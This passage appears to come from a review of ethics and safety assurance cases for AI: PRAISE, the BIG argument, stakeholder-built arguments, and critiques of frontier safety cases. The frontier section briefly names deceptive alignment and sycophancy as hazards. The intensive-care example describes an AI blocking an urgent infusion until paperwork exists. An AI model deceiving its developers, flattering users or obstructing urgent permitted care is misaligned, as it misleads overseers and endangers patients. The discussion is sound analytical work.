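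The workshops also produced practical proposals. Patients could choose a human caller or get a number to call with concerns. Hospitals could make clear who is responsible for mistakes, and both hospitals and Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff. These proposals are more specific than many statements of ethical principles because they would address particular problems in the matrices.

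Half of the paper's six authors worked for Ufonia, but the team still found risks that the company's product creates for clinicians. Kaas and colleagues planned to involve patient representatives and frontline clinicians only later. They also had no common scale for comparing benefits and risks, such as a patient's shorter wait and a clinician's legal liability.

In 2025, Zhou and Chen built ethics assurance cases for their hiring filter. They based the cases on what users require, evidence that the system meets those requirements, and validation of that evidence. A case study like this can show that a method is workable, but not that real applicants are treated fairly.

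### Ethics at the top, models at the bottom

PRAISE includes physical safety but does not explain how to show that a brake holds or a vision model works. Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects PRAISE to more technical arguments. The table applies the levels of the BIG argument to the care robot.

| Level | Main claim | Example from the care robot |
|---|---|---|
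| Ethics | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Stroke survivors do not bear more risk for a poorer service |
| System safety | The whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its life | If the grip slips, the robot stops before her body leaves the mattress |
| Model safety | Each model meets the safety requirements the engineers gave it | The vision model does not mistake a folded blanket for her shoulder |

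Requirements pass down through these levels, and evidence passes back up. If the vision model fails its test, the engineers have to repair it, add protection elsewhere in the robot, or withdraw the safety claim. If they withdraw the claim, the ethics argument also loses part of its support, however large the robot's benefits. This structure also provides the separate finding on physical risk that a joint assessment needs.

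Habli and colleagues show how a hazard can reach the lowest level with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs, a vasopressor, raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can harm the patient. The original model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in only 3% of them. The researchers added this term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

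λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and 0.5λ for a change of 1.25. The retrained model also received information about relative changes in dose and no longer used one of its other inputs. It recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

An inspector can trace this penalty to the harm it is meant to prevent. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone at the system level has to decide whether to add another safeguard, such as an alert before any large change. The figures also compare the model only with what clinicians did, so they do not show whether patients would recover better.

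Autonomy belongs in the lower levels of the argument as well as at the top, because it also affects physical safety. Many systems rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and that person, like the Dutch caseworkers who use Avola, needs the time and authority to disagree. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion, but in an emergency they may have to start without one. An AI system that blocked the infusion until the prescription was in the electronic record would take away this freedom and could delay urgent treatment.

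Transparency affects safety in a similar way. Habli and colleagues judge explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. A page of accurate sensor readings in the middle of a lift would fail because a remote supervisor could not use it in time. A short message such as "Left hand slipping, stop?" would be better. Inspectors need different information, such as whether every patient in the training images wore a hospital gown.

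The BIG argument has not been fully tested. Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethics level with a dressing robot, the system level with cases such as a satellite that detects wildfires, and the model level with cases such as the sepsis model. They don't follow any single product through all the levels, so the examples don't test how well the levels connect. They call urgently for case studies of real systems.

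### Building the argument from the bottom up

PRAISE and the BIG argument begin with the same four ethical principles for every product. Burr and Leslie let each project team, together with the people affected, decide which goals matter most. Throughout the project, the team repeatedly reflects on its goals, acts on them, and justifies the result with evidence.

One example is a hospital tool that predicts which incoming patients are likely to deteriorate. The team making the assurance argument claims that health professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting helps advance health equity, and it defines "health equity". Claiming only that "the tool is fair" would be too vague, because nobody could tell what evidence would support it. The team then looks for properties that would make its claim true. For example, poorer patients may have had fewer diagnostic tests because they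 live far from a clinic, so the team asks experts to check whether the training data underestimate how ill these patients are.

The team also needs a warrant, which is a reason to accept that the evidence supports the claim. If the team adjusts the model to meet a mathematical definition of fairness, a good test result supports the claim only when that definition suits this hospital. Burr and Leslie suggest that a representative group of stakeholders and experts could choose the definition, and the team could cite the group's discussion as the warrant.

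Burr and Leslie expect patterns that emerge from such cases to have more legitimacy than patterns experts impose. If several hospitals reach similar arguments independently, others can start from the shared structure. Patterns can also come from discussions with stakeholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* reports that the institute's researchers co-developed a pattern for explainability after a series of stakeholder events in 2022. *Fair by design* (2024) uses Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, an open-source tool for this kind of assurance, to help developers argue that a clinical decision support system is fair.

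A company that is free to choose its goals can also avoid its worst problem. The care robot's manufacturer could write an excellent fairness case for its speech model and never mention the bedroom camera. Under PRAISE, it would have to fill in the privacy risks, though a fixed template could still miss a concern that matters greatly to users. Porter and colleagues call PRAISE a hybrid because affected people help fill in the template and may revise it. PRAISE is the better starting point for a commercial product, as long as users really can add to the template.

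Burr and Leslie recognise that a company might use an ethical assurance case as good publicity for a bad project. They reply that writing the argument down makes its gaps visible. Critics can find those gaps only if they can see both the argument and the evidence, but the manufacturer may want to keep its test data secret. Burr and Leslie suggest that independent auditors could examine sensitive evidence while the public gets a plainer version.

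### Hazards in frontier AI safety cases

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on these safety cases has borrowed the term from safety engineering without many of that field's methods. One influential paper focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

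This definition leaves out most ethical hazards. Feakins and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without causing thousands of deaths. They also ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars and, if so, "who decides?" In ISO/IEC's terms, the threshold wrongly merges identifying a hazard with rating its risk.

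The narrow definition can also hide the side effects of protective measures. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons, which can also make it more sycophantic. The risk owner may decide to accept this side effect, perhaps sensibly, but a safety case that lists only catastrophes has no obvious place to record the decision.

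Their sample argument does not fully solve this problem. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They chose these events to build on existing work, but the argument leaves out harms such as a model flattering a user into a bad decision.

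Feakins and colleagues also object that many of these safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by test results, and they continue to monitor it in service. The same applies to ethical hazards, because a company that waits until just before release to look for unfairness has already chosen the training data.

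A developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every product that will use it, so a narrower safety case is reasonable. Habli and colleagues propose that the developer control dangerous capabilities first, then assess the risk again once the context of use is known. If the care robot's manufacturer used such a model for conversation, the manufacturer would need its own argument about loneliness, dependence and privacy, because the developer's evidence about weapons would not address those risks.

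### Do assurance cases work?

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but acknowledge that industries adopted them because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence of their benefits. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, which Burr and Leslie quote, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that the document had missed the key dangers and that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise.

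One bad safety case does not show that the method fails, but it is also difficult to show that the method works. Burr and Leslie report two reasons: practice differs so much between industries that it is hard to tell which part of a safety case helps, and the accidents it is meant to prevent are rare. For example, a type of aircraft that averages one serious accident every 20 years has about a 61% chance of getting through any ten-year period without one. If a safety case halved the accident rate, that chance would rise to 78%, so a decade without an accident would be very weak evidence that the safety case worked.

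Porter and colleagues suggest three early signs that PRAISE works: people can apply it to a real system, it reveals problems that other methods would miss, and it leads to changes that make the system fairer. The Dora workshops provide some evidence that people can apply it. The workshops also drew attention to clinicians' autonomy, but no second team examined Dora with another method, so it is unclear whether PRAISE was needed to raise this issue. Workshop participants proposed changes, but Kaas and colleagues do not report whether anybody made them or if they helped.

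A more basic gap is that Porter and colleagues do not specify how much psychological harm, loss of privacy or bias is tolerable, or whether such thresholds exist. Burr and Leslie are also unsure whether the ALARP principle would work for ethical risks. Yet the justice argument starts from "tolerable" risks. Without a threshold, the people in the meeting must decide what is tolerable while negotiating over costs, which gives a powerful company its best chance to influence the result. They could reduce this danger by agreeing on limits before the company presents its design. For the care robot, one limit might be that nobody may open the bedroom camera without a recorded reason.

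Ethics assurance may be easier to test than safety assurance because many ethical harms happen often. Dora's difficulties with patients who speak little English could show up within weeks, whereas a new aircraft may fly for years before its first serious accident. Hospitals could start offering the proposed choice of a human caller at different times, in random order, and compare how many of these patients complete follow-up before and after.
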